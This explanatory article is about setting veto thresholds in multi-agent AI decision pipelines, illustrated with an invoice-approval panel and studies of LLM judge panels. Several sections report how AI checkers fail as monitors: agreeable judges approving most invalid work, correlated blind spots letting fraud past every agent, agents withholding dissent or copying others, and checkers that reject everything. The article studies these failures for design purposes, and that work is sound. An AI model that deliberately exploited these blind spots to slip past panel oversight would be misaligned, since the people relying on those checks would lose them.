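# Dissent-override rules in multi-agent decision pipelines: when one agent's objection should stop a decision, and how to set the threshold

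## What a dissent-override rule does, and when it pays

A dissent-override rule lets a minority stop a decision that the majority would have let through. It belongs in pipelines where several AI agents, or AI systems and people together, assess the same proposal before it is carried out. For example, a company might have three agents check each supplier invoice before paying it. Each agent is a language model with access to the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's payment history. An invoice arrives from a known supplier with a new bank account number. Two agents approve the payment, but the third objects because the account details changed four days before the invoice came in. A majority vote would send the money that afternoon, while a rule that needs only one objection would block the payment.

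The three agents form a panel, meaning a group of agents that each assess the same proposed decision. An objection is a panel member's judgement that the decision should not go ahead. Many pipelines add a synthesiser, another agent that combines the panel members' written assessments into one decision. When a dissent-override rule fires, the objection overrides the majority or the synthesiser, and the pipeline falls back on a safe default, which here is holding the payment. Designers pick a safe default because its worst outcome is tolerable, though it can still do some harm, such as losing an early-payment discount or annoying a supplier. Holding suits payments because paying an invoice late does little damage, but a late dose of medicine may do a lot, so a pipeline that orders medicines needs a different default.

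Such a pipeline can make two kinds of error: missed harms, where a harmful decision goes ahead (such as a payment to a fraudster), and false blocks, where the rule stops a sound decision. The override threshold is the number of objections, the stated confidence or the estimated probability of harm at which the rule fires. With a fixed set of agents, a lower threshold means fewer missed harms but more false blocks, so the company that sets it is choosing how much of one error to accept to avoid the other.

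### How panels usually combine their answers

Most panels take a vote, talk until enough members agree, or leave the decision to a synthesiser. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus*, compared four kinds of voting with three levels of required agreement, from more than half the agents to all of them, and kept everything else the same. Each panel had three agents with different expert personas, all running on the same Llama 3 model. With the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version, voting averaged 13.2 points higher than requiring agreement across three reasoning tests, though much of that gap came from one set of murder mysteries and almost none from StrategyQA. Requiring agreement scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests.

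Those averages are of little use for judging payments, but a side result is more relevant. One of the tests includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, so the right response is to decline. On those questions, requiring agreement worked better than voting, and stricter levels of agreement worked better still. Declining to answer resembles holding a payment, and requiring unanimity gives every member a veto. This is only weak evidence, because the models are small and old by now and the test samples were limited. Another result suggests that the agents are too agreeable to raise many objections, a problem that no threshold can fix. When they could vote for as many answers as they liked, 59% of the discussions ended without a decision, because the agents tended to vote for everything.

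Synthesis involves no count. The synthesiser can mention the changed bank account in its summary and still approve the payment, and nobody can say how many objections would have changed the result. A dissent-override rule sets that number in advance. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) gives a complete example. The system rejects a proposal if any evaluator with veto rights rejects it, or if the number of rejections reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, it approves the proposal if enough evaluators approve, and escalates it if they don't. For the payments company, escalation would mean sending the case to a human reviewer. If the three payment agents had no veto rights, a rejection threshold of two and an approval quorum of three, one agent's objection would be enough to send the disputed invoice to that reviewer.

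Industrial shutdown systems use the same kind of count. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a plant where two of three pressure sensors must register a fault before the shutdown starts (two-out-of-three voting), while either of two valves is enough to stop the flow (one-out-of-two). Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies a similar rule to people. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not apply where Union or national law considers it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, instead of the original date of 2 August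 2026.

### What the jury theorem promises

The classic argument for trusting the majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out in modern form. Suppose that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties). If each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three agents and 83.7% with five. On this view, the lone objector to the invoice is most likely wrong, and letting it prevail loses the accuracy gained by having a panel.

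That argument is weaker for the cases at issue here, even if every assumption holds, because a dissent-override rule only changes the outcome when the panel splits, and split panels are less reliable than average. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is the probability that each adviser is right and q the probability that each is wrong. Fourteen advisers with 70% accuracy reach 93.8% overall but only 84.5% after an 8–6 vote. When three such agents split two to one, the majority is right exactly 70% of the time, the same as one agent alone, because the objection cancels one of the two approvals. The 78.4% for three agents averages these split votes with unanimous ones, which are right 92.7% of the time.

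Independence is the most important assumption, and it is easily violated, even with secret ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that votes correlate whenever they have common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at the problem. Three agents that read the same forged purchase order will tend to err together even if they never communicate. When agents make mistakes on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their votes add less information than their number suggests.

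One repair is to assume independence only after fixing the shared circumstances, so that on a particular purchase order, one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption is much more plausible, but in some misleading circumstances each voter does worse than a coin toss, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the resulting floor on error for groups of problem-solvers. As the group grows without limit, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared factors have pushed the members' accuracy below one half. Correlation that only adds noise, and never pushes accuracy that low, slows the majority's convergence on the correct answer but doesn't stop it.

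If the correlation between any two votes is γ, the standard estimate is that n voters are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, measured by how tightly the share of correct votes clusters around its average. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the underlying variance formula and concludes that more agents do not guarantee a better majority. Language models do make correlated errors, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges provided only about two effective votes.

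So Condorcet gives a good reason to follow majorities when the agents' errors are independent enough. But he doesn't show that a wrong approval and a wrong objection matter equally, and for a payments department they plainly do not.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the payment is harmful, given everything known about it, including how each agent voted. Let H be the cost of a missed harm and B the cost of a false block. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of pH. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when

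(1 − p)B < pH, which rearranges to p > B/(B + H).

If a missed harm costs 100 and a false block costs 5, the pipeline should hold a payment when the probability of harm exceeds 5/105, or 4.8%. A payment that is 95% likely to be fine should still wait. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives this derivation for classifiers in general. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point with credit cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate. The threshold rises to 50% only when the two errors cost the same, and then a payment that is probably fine should proceed.

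Both costs are differences, and they are easy to get wrong. H is the loss from letting a harmful payment out, minus the cost of holding that same payment. Suppose a fraud would lose the company 100 and holding any payment, good or bad, takes 5 in staff time. Then H is 95, B is 5 and the threshold is 5%. Subtracting the holding cost makes little difference here, but it matters more as that cost rises. Elkan found the same kind of mistake in a widely used German credit dataset. Its cost table assigns the bank a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash in either case, but the table counts the forgone profit as though the bank had paid it out.

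Costs also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent card transaction is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Under the rule, the bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction when the probability of fraud passes 15%, and a $1,000 transaction when it passes 3.8%. A company whose agents assess both stationery orders and machinery purchases should not expect the same threshold number of objections to suit both.

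False blocks also do less visible damage. Engineers call an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip. According to Ye, too many spurious trips lead to lost production, more human intervention (with more chances for human error), and operators who stop trusting the safety system and bypass it. In an office, a clerk might similarly release every held payment without reading why the rule held it. B therefore tends to rise with the number of false blocks, and a company that counts only the minutes of delay will set its threshold too low. When someone has time to review the decision, there is also a review band, the range of harm probabilities in which escalating has a lower expected loss than either proceeding or blocking.

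### One objection, two or three

Applying the rule means converting the panel's votes into a probability, which requires some assumptions about the agents. Suppose each agent objects to 60% of harmful payments and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. Suppose also that the agents miss harmful payments independently of each other, and that their wrong objections to sound payments are independent too.

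Under a single veto, where any one objection blocks a payment, a harmful payment goes through only if all three agents miss it. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the rule catches 93.6% of harmful payments. It also blocks every sound payment to which at least one agent wrongly objects, which is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3% of them. Requiring two objections, which is a majority vote among three agents, catches 64.8% of harmful payments and blocks only 0.7% of sound ones. Requiring all three objections catches about a fifth of harmful payments and blocks almost no sound ones.

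The best of these depends on the base rate, which is the share of proposed payments that would be harmful. With H at 100 and B at 5, the table shows the net saving per 1,000 payments compared with letting every payment through.

| | One objection blocks | Two objections block | Three objections block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payments caught | 93.6% | 64.8% | 21.6% |
| Sound payments blocked | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
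| Net saving, 1% base rate | 230 | 612 | 215 |
| Net saving, 5% base rate | 4,003 | 3,206 | 1,079 |

At a base rate of 1%, ten payments in a thousand are harmful. The single veto catches 9.4 of them on average, worth 936, but it also blocks 141 sound payments, at a cost of 706. The two-objection rule catches only 6.5, worth 648, but it does better overall because it blocks only seven sound payments. At a base rate of 5%, the single veto does better. It catches 14 more harmful payments than the two-objection rule, worth 1,440, and its additional false blocks cost 643. The two rules break even at a base rate of about 2.3%.

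Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a dissent-override rule is worth using. At a 1% base rate, a pipeline that approves everything makes 10 mistakes per thousand decisions. The two-objection rule makes 10.7, so it is slightly less accurate than having no panel, even though it saves 612.

The reversal follows from Bayes' rule. An objection from one of these agents is twelve times as likely on a harmful payment as on a sound one (60% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of harm by 12. An approval multiplies them by 0.42 (40% against 95%), so one objection and two approvals together multiply the odds by only about 2.1. At a base rate of 1%, the probability of harm after a two-to-one approval is 2.1%, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so the payment should go through. At a base rate of 5%, the probability is 10.1%, so the payment should wait. Two objections and one approval raise the probability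 well above the threshold at either base rate, to 38% and 76%.

A rule's overall hit rate can be high enough to justify the rule even when some of its stops lose money. At the 1% base rate, 6.2% of the payments that the single veto stops are harmful, which is above the break-even rate of 4.8%, so the single veto is better than no rule. But the payments with two or three objections raise that average. Stopping those with exactly one objection loses the company 382 per thousand payments processed, which is the whole difference between 612 and 230.

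A test set can mislead in a similar way. Developers often test on data in which harmful cases are much more common than in real life, since otherwise there would be too few to learn from. This can make the case for giving every agent a veto look stronger than it is. If half the test payments are harmful and a lone objection is right 68% of the time, the same agents with the same error rates will be right only 2.1% of the time when they object alone in a setting where 1% of payments are harmful. Elkan proves the general formula for this conversion. It assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that live frauds look like the frauds in the test, which is doubtful when fraudsters adapt.

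*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) combines the base rate and the costs into a single number, κ, which is the ratio of harmful to sound proposals multiplied by the ratio of H to B. In the payments example, κ is 0.20 at a 1% base rate and 1.05 at 5%, and the single veto becomes the better rule once κ passes 0.47. Doubling H changes κ exactly as much as doubling the odds of harm, which is what Ling and Sheng mean when they call base rates and costs interchangeable. κ is useful when a team can't agree on H. If a finance team has a 1% base rate and its estimates of H run from 50 to 200, κ runs from 0.10 to 0.40. The two-objection rule is better across that whole range, so the team can choose it without settling on a value for H.

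Whether one objection should stop a payment also depends on how accurate the objecting agent is. If one agent wrongly objected to only 1% of sound payments instead of 5%, its lone objection would imply a 9.7% probability of harm even at the 1% base rate, and the pipeline should hold the payment. A rule that only counts objections ignores this difference in accuracy.

Weak agents are a separate reason to prefer a low threshold. Majority voting amplifies whatever the agents usually do, so if each agent usually misses harm, the majority misses it even more often. Three agents that each catch 40% of harmful payments together catch only 35% under the two-objection rule, compared with 78% under the single veto. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this weakness, because when harm is rare, an agent that approves nearly everything is right nearly all the time. A better test is whether each agent catches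 more than half of the harmful cases.

### When all three miss the same harms

So far the agents have missed different payments. Suppose instead that none of the three can detect 30% of harmful payments. For instance, a criminal who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox can make every document the agents read look genuine. If each agent still catches 60% of harmful payments overall, it must catch 86% of the rest. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

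The single veto now catches 69.8% of harms, down from 93.6%. The two-objection rule catches 66.1%, slightly more than before, because the agents agree more often on the harms they can detect. The single veto has therefore lost nearly all of its advantage in catching harms. False blocks remain at 14.3% for the single veto and 0.7% for the two-objection rule, since the blindness affects only harmful payments.

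At a 5% base rate, the two-objection rule now saves 3,272 per thousand payments and the single veto saves 2,812, so the earlier reversal is gone. At 1%, the single veto loses 8, so the company would do very slightly better with no panel. The single veto now overtakes the two-objection rule at a base rate of about 15.6%, up from 2.3%.

A lone objection is now weak evidence that a payment is sound. These agents nearly always catch a visible harm, and usually at least two of them do, so only 3.7% of harmful payments draw exactly one objection, compared with 13.5% of sound ones. If 5% of all payments are harmful, a payment with one objection has a 1.4% probability of being harmful, compared with 1.8% for a payment that all three agents approve.

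That last result depends on total blindness and on agents that are otherwise equally good, so it can't be assumed to hold for real agents. It does show that the case for a single veto rests on agents missing different harms. For example, if only one of the three agents can read the log of phone calls with suppliers, and the only sign of fraud is in that log, we would expect that agent to object alone.

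Adding more agents of the same kind would not help, because the catch rate cannot exceed 70% and the single veto would block more sound payments with each agent added. With ten such agents, it would block 40% of sound payments.

Shared mistakes on sound payments favor the single veto. If all three agents wrongly object to the same 5% of sound payments (every first payment to a foreign supplier, say), the single veto blocks 5% of sound payments, compared with 14.3% if their errors were independent. The two-objection rule also blocks 5%, compared with 0.7%. This is why *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* uses separate correlations for good and bad proposals. One average correlation isn't enough to set the threshold, because shared errors make a single veto miss more harmful payments but block fewer sound ones.

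Some of the overlap arises because agents read each other's answers before they vote. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this process. Some agents that disagree keep quiet, and some adopt an answer because another agent has stated it, but agents that meet open disagreement may correct themselves. In the model, discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if the rate of withheld dissent stays below γ/(γ + a), where γ is here the net rate of correction and a is the rate at which agents adopt stated answers. If a is three times γ, discussion can overturn the majority only if fewer than a quarter of dissents are withheld.

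A dissent-override rule can't count an objection that an agent withholds. Experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues offer weak evidence that agents should form their views before discussion. Accuracy fell slightly as they added rounds of discussion before the vote, and rose by about 3.3% when each agent first drafted an answer alone. A pipeline that counts objections should record each agent's vote before that agent reads anyone else's. The agents can still talk afterwards, with the original objections on file.

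## Fourteen AI judges and a four-vote veto

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tried different thresholds on a panel of fourteen language models that checked feedback on homework. High-school students had submitted 366 faulty Python programs for 69 assignments, and language models wrote comments telling them what to fix. The judges marked each comment valid or invalid. Here, an "invalid" verdict is an objection, letting a bad comment through is a missed harm, and rejecting a good comment is a false block.

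To find out which verdicts were right, human experts labelled every comment from six of the models that wrote feedback. Labelling five of the six sets took about 200 hours. The experts marked a comment invalid if its advice was wrong or if it referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Comments that only explained the code or suggested tidying it up counted as valid. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

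### Judges that nearly always agree

A judge's true positive rate is the share of valid comments that it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of invalid comments that it rejects. Most of the fourteen judges had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%, so they accepted more than three-quarters of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

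Overall accuracy hides how many bad comments the judges miss, because a program that accepted every comment would be right 92.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad comments (53.5%) but had the lowest true positive rate (83.8%). Those two rates imply an accuracy of about 81.5%, so the judge that was best at catching errors scores below a program that accepts everything. Simple agreement with human verdicts also overstates how well judges perform. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that correcting for chance agreement lowered their scores by 33 to 41 points on MT-Bench, a common test for chatbots.

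The fourteen judges also missed many of the same comments. About 26% of the invalid comments got past all fourteen, according to the study's text (a figure caption gives 29%). Even a one-vote veto could therefore have caught no more than about 74% of the invalid comments on this panel. If each judge had independently caught a fifth of the invalid comments, only 4.4% would have gotten past all fourteen.

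### Comparing the rules

Jain and colleagues wanted to score the models that write feedback, so they compared voting rules by how well each estimates the share of a model's comments that are valid. The experts put that share at 86.5% for GPT-4 and between 92.8% and 95.4% for the other five models. A rule's error for one model is the gap between the share of that model's comments the rule accepts and the share the experts accepted, and its maximum error is the largest of the six gaps.

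Many verdicts were unusable at first, and the researchers repaired what they could. The table gives the maximum error in percentage points before and after the repair. The first row follows from GPT-4's score.

| Rule | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every comment | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Simple majority (eight "valid" votes to accept) | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Veto (four "invalid" votes to reject) | 4.4 | 2.8 |

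Before the repair, the majority vote of fourteen models did worse than accepting everything, because missing votes made it reject too many good comments. Agreeableness can't explain its error of 14.8 points, since a rule that is too generous can overrate GPT-4 by at most 13.5 points and the other models by less.

### What a missing vote counts as

About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. Some judges misquoted the comment, and others gave the wrong line number or invented a label such as "partially valid". The majority rule accepted a comment only if at least eight judges called it valid, so every missing verdict had the same effect as an objection. Matching near-identical wording, cleaning up line numbers and translating the invented labels left 3.5% missing. These repairs cut the majority rule's maximum error by ten points and the veto's by only 1.6.

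When all fourteen judges vote, a veto at four objections is equivalent to a supermajority rule requiring eleven approvals, because four objections leave at most ten approvals. The rules differ when votes are missing, because a missing vote counts as an approval under the veto but as an objection under the supermajority rule. If ten judges approve a comment, two object and two return nothing usable, the comment passes under the veto because only two judges objected, but fails under the supermajority rule because only ten approved.

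Jain and colleagues tested a supermajority rule that needed ten approvals, and it did slightly worse than the veto. They attribute this to the missing votes. Over 92% of the comments were valid, so a rule that treats a missing vote as an objection mostly rejects good comments.

That is not a good reason for a payments company to treat a crashed agent as an approving one. Under a veto rule, if all three of its agents failed, the company would pay an invoice that no agent had checked. Failures are also unlikely to be random. Smaller models in the study tended to lose more verdicts, and a fraudster might find wording that garbles an agent's output. It would be safer to rerun the failed agent and hold or escalate the payment if the vote is still missing.

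A voting rule also has to cover ties. On a panel of fourteen, seven objections stop a comment under the "majority" rule, because the seven remaining approvals are not a majority.

### Why four votes worked best

The best threshold for estimating an overall score is the one where missed harms and false blocks come closest to cancelling out. The four-vote veto had a true positive rate of 95.5% and a true negative rate of 30.9%, so across all the labelled comments it rejected about 248 good ones and accepted about 313 bad ones. Because these errors largely cancelled out, it accepted 93.5% of the comments, close to the 92.4% that were valid. But about 561 of its decisions were wrong, compared with 453 if it had accepted everything.

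So a four-vote threshold can't be assumed to work elsewhere. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they needed the human labels to find it, and the 2.8-point error appears to come from the same six sets of comments they used to choose it. The error also depends on how common bad comments are. If half the comments had been bad and the veto's two rates had stayed the same, it would have accepted 82% of all comments instead of 50%, an error of 32 points.

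A company that blocks individual payments has a different aim, because a false block doesn't make up for a missed fraud. The veto helps modestly here. Simple majority had a true negative rate of 19.2%, and the veto catches about 53 more of the 453 bad comments while adding at most 248 false blocks. That is fewer than five false blocks per additional catch, which is worthwhile if a missed harm is twenty times as bad as a false block. If only 1% of the comments were bad, each additional catch could bring up to 38 false blocks, and the veto might not be worth it. In both cases, the veto still lets through more than two-thirds of the bad comments.

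*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) offers a more useful way to choose a threshold for checking mathematical proofs. The system runs the same check several times and rejects a proof if any run flags an error. Extra runs can only add objections, so they catch more faulty proofs but also reject more sound ones. The paper plots this whole trade-off instead of naming one best number of runs, so users can choose a point based on how they weigh missed errors against wrongly rejected proofs.

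### Correcting the score instead of the votes

No voting rule can catch an error that all the judges miss. If the aim is only to score a model, though, there is a way round this, which is to measure how biased each judge is and then correct for it. Let g be the true share of a model's comments that are valid, and let P be the share that a judge accepts. Then

P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR),

where TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. The first term covers the valid comments that the judge rightly accepts and the second covers the invalid ones that it wrongly accepts. For example, if 90% of a model's comments are valid and the judge has rates of 96% and 25%, it will accept 86.4% + 7.5% = 93.9% of them. Anyone who knows the judge's rates can work backwards:

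g = (P + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1) = 0.189 / 0.21 = 90%.

Jain and colleagues apply the equation to all fourteen judges and all fourteen feedback-writing models at once. This gives 196 observed acceptance rates for estimating 42 unknowns (one score per writing model and two rates per judge). The acceptance rates alone still aren't enough to determine the unknowns, because one could raise all the models' scores together and adjust the judges' rates so that the equation predicts exactly the same acceptance rates. For example, an acceptance rate of 93.9% also fits a perfect judge and a model whose comments are 93.9% valid.

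Human labels remove that ambiguity. The regression searches for the scores and rates that best reproduce the observed acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from what the labels show. The researchers got the best results by giving errors in the true negative rate ten times the weight of errors in the true positive rate. With no labelled sets, the maximum error was 15.8 points. One labelled set reduced it to about the level of the best veto, and five reduced it to 1.2 points.

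Jain and colleagues describe this as a twofold improvement on the veto, but the comparison is uneven. The regression is fitted on five of the six sets and tested on the remaining one, so its 1.2 is an average over six separate tests, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six results. The regression is probably still better. On the unrepaired data, it had a lower error than the best voting rule for every choice of four or five labelled sets.

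The correction is also fragile when judges are this agreeable. Dividing by 0.21 turns a one-point error in the acceptance rate into an error of almost five points in the score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this divisor is small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation for one judge and derives a confidence interval. For the judge in the example, with 100 labelled comments of each kind, its variance formula gives a margin of about 17 points either way, even if the judge's acceptance rate is known exactly. A judge with rates of 90% and 70% would have a margin of about 9 points.

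The regression also assumes that each judge has the same true positive and true negative rates whichever model wrote the comments. The veto's results cast doubt on this. If its rates of 95.5% and 30.9% had applied equally to every model, it would have overrated GPT-4 by 5.4 points, more than its maximum error even before the repair. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder for a checker to spot. Suppose a judge's true negative rate is 25% on the older models that people have labelled but only 15% on a new one. The correction would then give the new model a score of about 95% when its true score is 90%.

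The regression can't replace a dissent-override rule. The payments company could use it to estimate that 3% of its invoices are fraudulent, but not to decide which ones to hold.

### Are newer judges still agreeable?

These results all come from one task, and the judges were models from 2025 or earlier. Later studies use different tasks, and none compares a four-vote veto with a majority vote, but they show whether newer judges make the same kind of mistake.

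Some AI judges are more likely to approve a bad answer than to reject a good one. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested judges on whether responses violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

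*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample. It asked seven judges, most of them newer than those in the homework study, whether 3,241 pieces of code were correct. A full set of software tests determined the right answers, and 80.4% of the code passed. Individual judges' rejection rates ranged from 10.5% to 52.6%. Together with the judges' accuracy, these rates imply true negative rates of about 44% to 78% and true positive rates of about 54% to 98%. When the panel split four to three, the majority rejected 33.7% of the correct code, compared with 7.5% when the vote was less close.

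A low veto threshold would be a poor choice for that panel. Its strictest judge rejects more than half of the code, so a one-vote veto would reject at least that much. Even the majority vote was only 82.4% accurate, compared with 87.2% for the best single judge. The four-vote veto helped in the homework study because nearly all the judges were too lenient, but several judges on Shu's panel are too strict.

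Strictness also depends on how developers set a judge up. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) used judges that estimate the probability that an answer is right and accept it if that probability is above a cut-off. At the default cut-off, they accepted between 18% and 55% of the wrong answers. Reducing the share of all answers accepted to 35% required a cut-off between 0.97 and 0.998 for most of the judges. At that level, the judges rejected mostly answers that they had rated as probably correct, so a vote to reject is much weaker evidence of a problem than the same vote at the default cut-off.

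In the extreme case, a panel member objects to everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) had language models write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed its task. In one batch of 222 such programs, between 68 and 75 rejected every test case, good or bad, depending on the test conditions. Those programs accounted for over 93% of the false rejections. A panel that included one of them would approve nothing under a one-vote veto, and under a four-vote veto it would need only three objections from the other members to reject.

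## Learning when to overturn a two-to-one vote

A rule that counts objections gives careful and careless ones the same weight. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart by how the agents argued. They trained a small classifier on records of past debates to decide when the dissenting agent should overrule the other two. When it does, the system adopts the dissenter's answer instead of holding the decision. Adopting that answer requires stronger evidence than holding the decision, which is a safe default.

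### What the classifier looks at

The panel had three agents from different vendors. GPT-4o-mini played a "Rigorous Auditor" and was told to distrust groupthink and keep its answer unless it found a genuine error in its own logic. Gemini 2.0 Flash played a "Balanced Analyst". Claude Haiku 4.5 played an "Intuitive Challenger", whose prompt said that confident-sounding arguments could sometimes sway it. Each agent first answered alone. Then, in each of two debate rounds, it read the others' latest reasoning, answered again, and stated whether it had changed its position and why.

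The 1,754 questions came from six public tests of science, mathematics, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. After the debate, the agents split two to one on 686 of them (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Majority voting answered 74.3% of all the questions correctly. An arbiter that always knew when to side with the minority would have reached 84.3%.

The classifier uses 22 features of each split. Ten describe the debate, such as whether the minority kept its answer throughout, whether each side brought new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the agents gave at the start. The last eight come from GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without seeing the correct answer. It scores each side from 1 to 5 and notes, for example, whether the minority found a logical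 error in the majority's case.

The system kept 73% of its net gain when it used only the debate features. The vote features add almost nothing, and two of them can't add anything because they are the same in every two-to-one split, where the majority always leads by one vote and there are always two final answers.

The classifier is LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. It outputs an estimated probability that the minority is right. He and colleagues divided the splits into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other four (out-of-fold predictions). For each of the six tests, they then tried every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the largest net gain, provided it overturned no more than 5% of correct majorities.

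### Why the judge lost and the classifier won

A right reversal replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, and a wrong reversal does the opposite. The net change is the number of right reversals minus the number of wrong ones, as a share of all 1,754 questions.

| Rule for split votes | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Share right | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt the minority's answer | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 |
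| GPT-4o reads the debate and rules | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 |
| Best single feature, with a threshold | 7 | 3 | 70.0% | +0.23 |
| Logistic regression on all features | 24 | 12 | 66.7% | +0.68 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 |

GPT-4o correctly overturned the majority 70 times and the classifier only 39, yet the panel did worse with GPT-4o than with a plain majority vote. If right and wrong reversals matter equally, a method improves on the majority vote only when more than half of its reversals are right. The minority was wrong 2.9 times as often as it was right, so by Bayes' rule a method must be more than 2.9 times as likely to side with the minority when the minority is right as when it is wrong. GPT-4o sided with the minority in 40% of the splits where the minority was right and 18% of those where it was wrong, a ratio of only 2.2, compared with about 13 for the classifier.

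He and colleagues blame the judge's failure on blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating agents. A simpler explanation for at least part of the failure is that the judge had no threshold and could overturn a majority on a slight preference. The best single feature in the table is the difference between GPT-4o's scores for the two sides. When the system acted only on differences above a tuned threshold, the same model's scores produced a small gain, though ten reversals are too few to settle the matter.

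The table probably also overstates the damage done by the cruder rules. It counts all 511 splits where the minority was wrong as wrong reversals, but sometimes the majority was wrong too, and a reversal only replaced one wrong answer with another. If the majority had been right in all of those splits, unanimous answers on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, would have been wrong 39% of the time, compared with 21% for majorities in split votes, and it is hard to believe that unanimous answers were less reliable.

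### When the two errors cost different amounts

The cost rule for blocking payments also applies to reversals. If one side must be right, a reversal is worthwhile when the minority's chance of being right exceeds L/(L + G), where L is the loss from a wrong reversal and G is the gain from a right one. If L is four times G, the threshold is 80%. The classifier made 39 right reversals and 9 wrong ones, so it would break even if L were about 4.3 times G. The threshold falls as G grows relative to L, and if G were more than 2.7 times L, even the GPT-4o judge would do better than the classifier.

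In practice, one kind of wrong decision usually does more harm than the other, so the threshold for overriding the majority should depend on which answer the dissenting agent gives. Suppose that paying a duplicate invoice costs a company 50 and rejecting a genuine one costs 5. A lone agent that wants to reject should prevail if it has more than a 9% chance of being right, but a lone agent that wants to pay needs more than a 91% chance. Using the same threshold for both answers suits test questions, where all wrong answers count equally, but it would suit few payments departments.

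A designer also cannot use those percentages directly as thresholds on the classifier's score, because the score overstates the chance that a reversal is right. On the CommonsenseQA benchmark, the system overturned majorities only when the score exceeded 0.88, but three of its five reversals were right. On MMLU-STEM, the threshold was 0.76, and 16 of 23 reversals (70%) were right.

### How much of the gain would survive

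He and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same out-of-fold predictions they used to report the results. They did not train the classifier on the answers to the questions it scored, but they did use those answers to choose the thresholds. The positive result on all six tests is also less impressive than it sounds because a loss is unlikely when the threshold can be set so high that almost nothing changes. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the chosen threshold was 0.94 and the system made one reversal, which happened to be right.

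Some of the tests also had very few splits. ARC-Challenge, a science test, had 33, and the majority was right in at most 19 of them. If the 5% cap applies to those 19, it allows less than one wrong reversal, so the search could only return a threshold that produced none. The test's five right reversals and no wrong ones are therefore weak evidence of how the threshold would perform on new questions. Over all six tests, the results of 48 reversals are consistent with a true success rate between 68% and 90%, even before allowing for how the thresholds were chosen.

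With one threshold for all the tests, the best gain was 1.08 points, at a threshold of 0.81. That is about 19 more correct answers instead of 30. This figure is still somewhat inflated, because the threshold was picked from many using the same data it was scored on, but the search had to set only one threshold instead of six. The system also gained between 1.31 and 2.00 points in all 20 runs with different random seeds. Those runs reused the same questions, so they only show that the result doesn't depend on chance in the training. He et al. acknowledge the risk of overfitting and suggest choosing thresholds by cross-validation.

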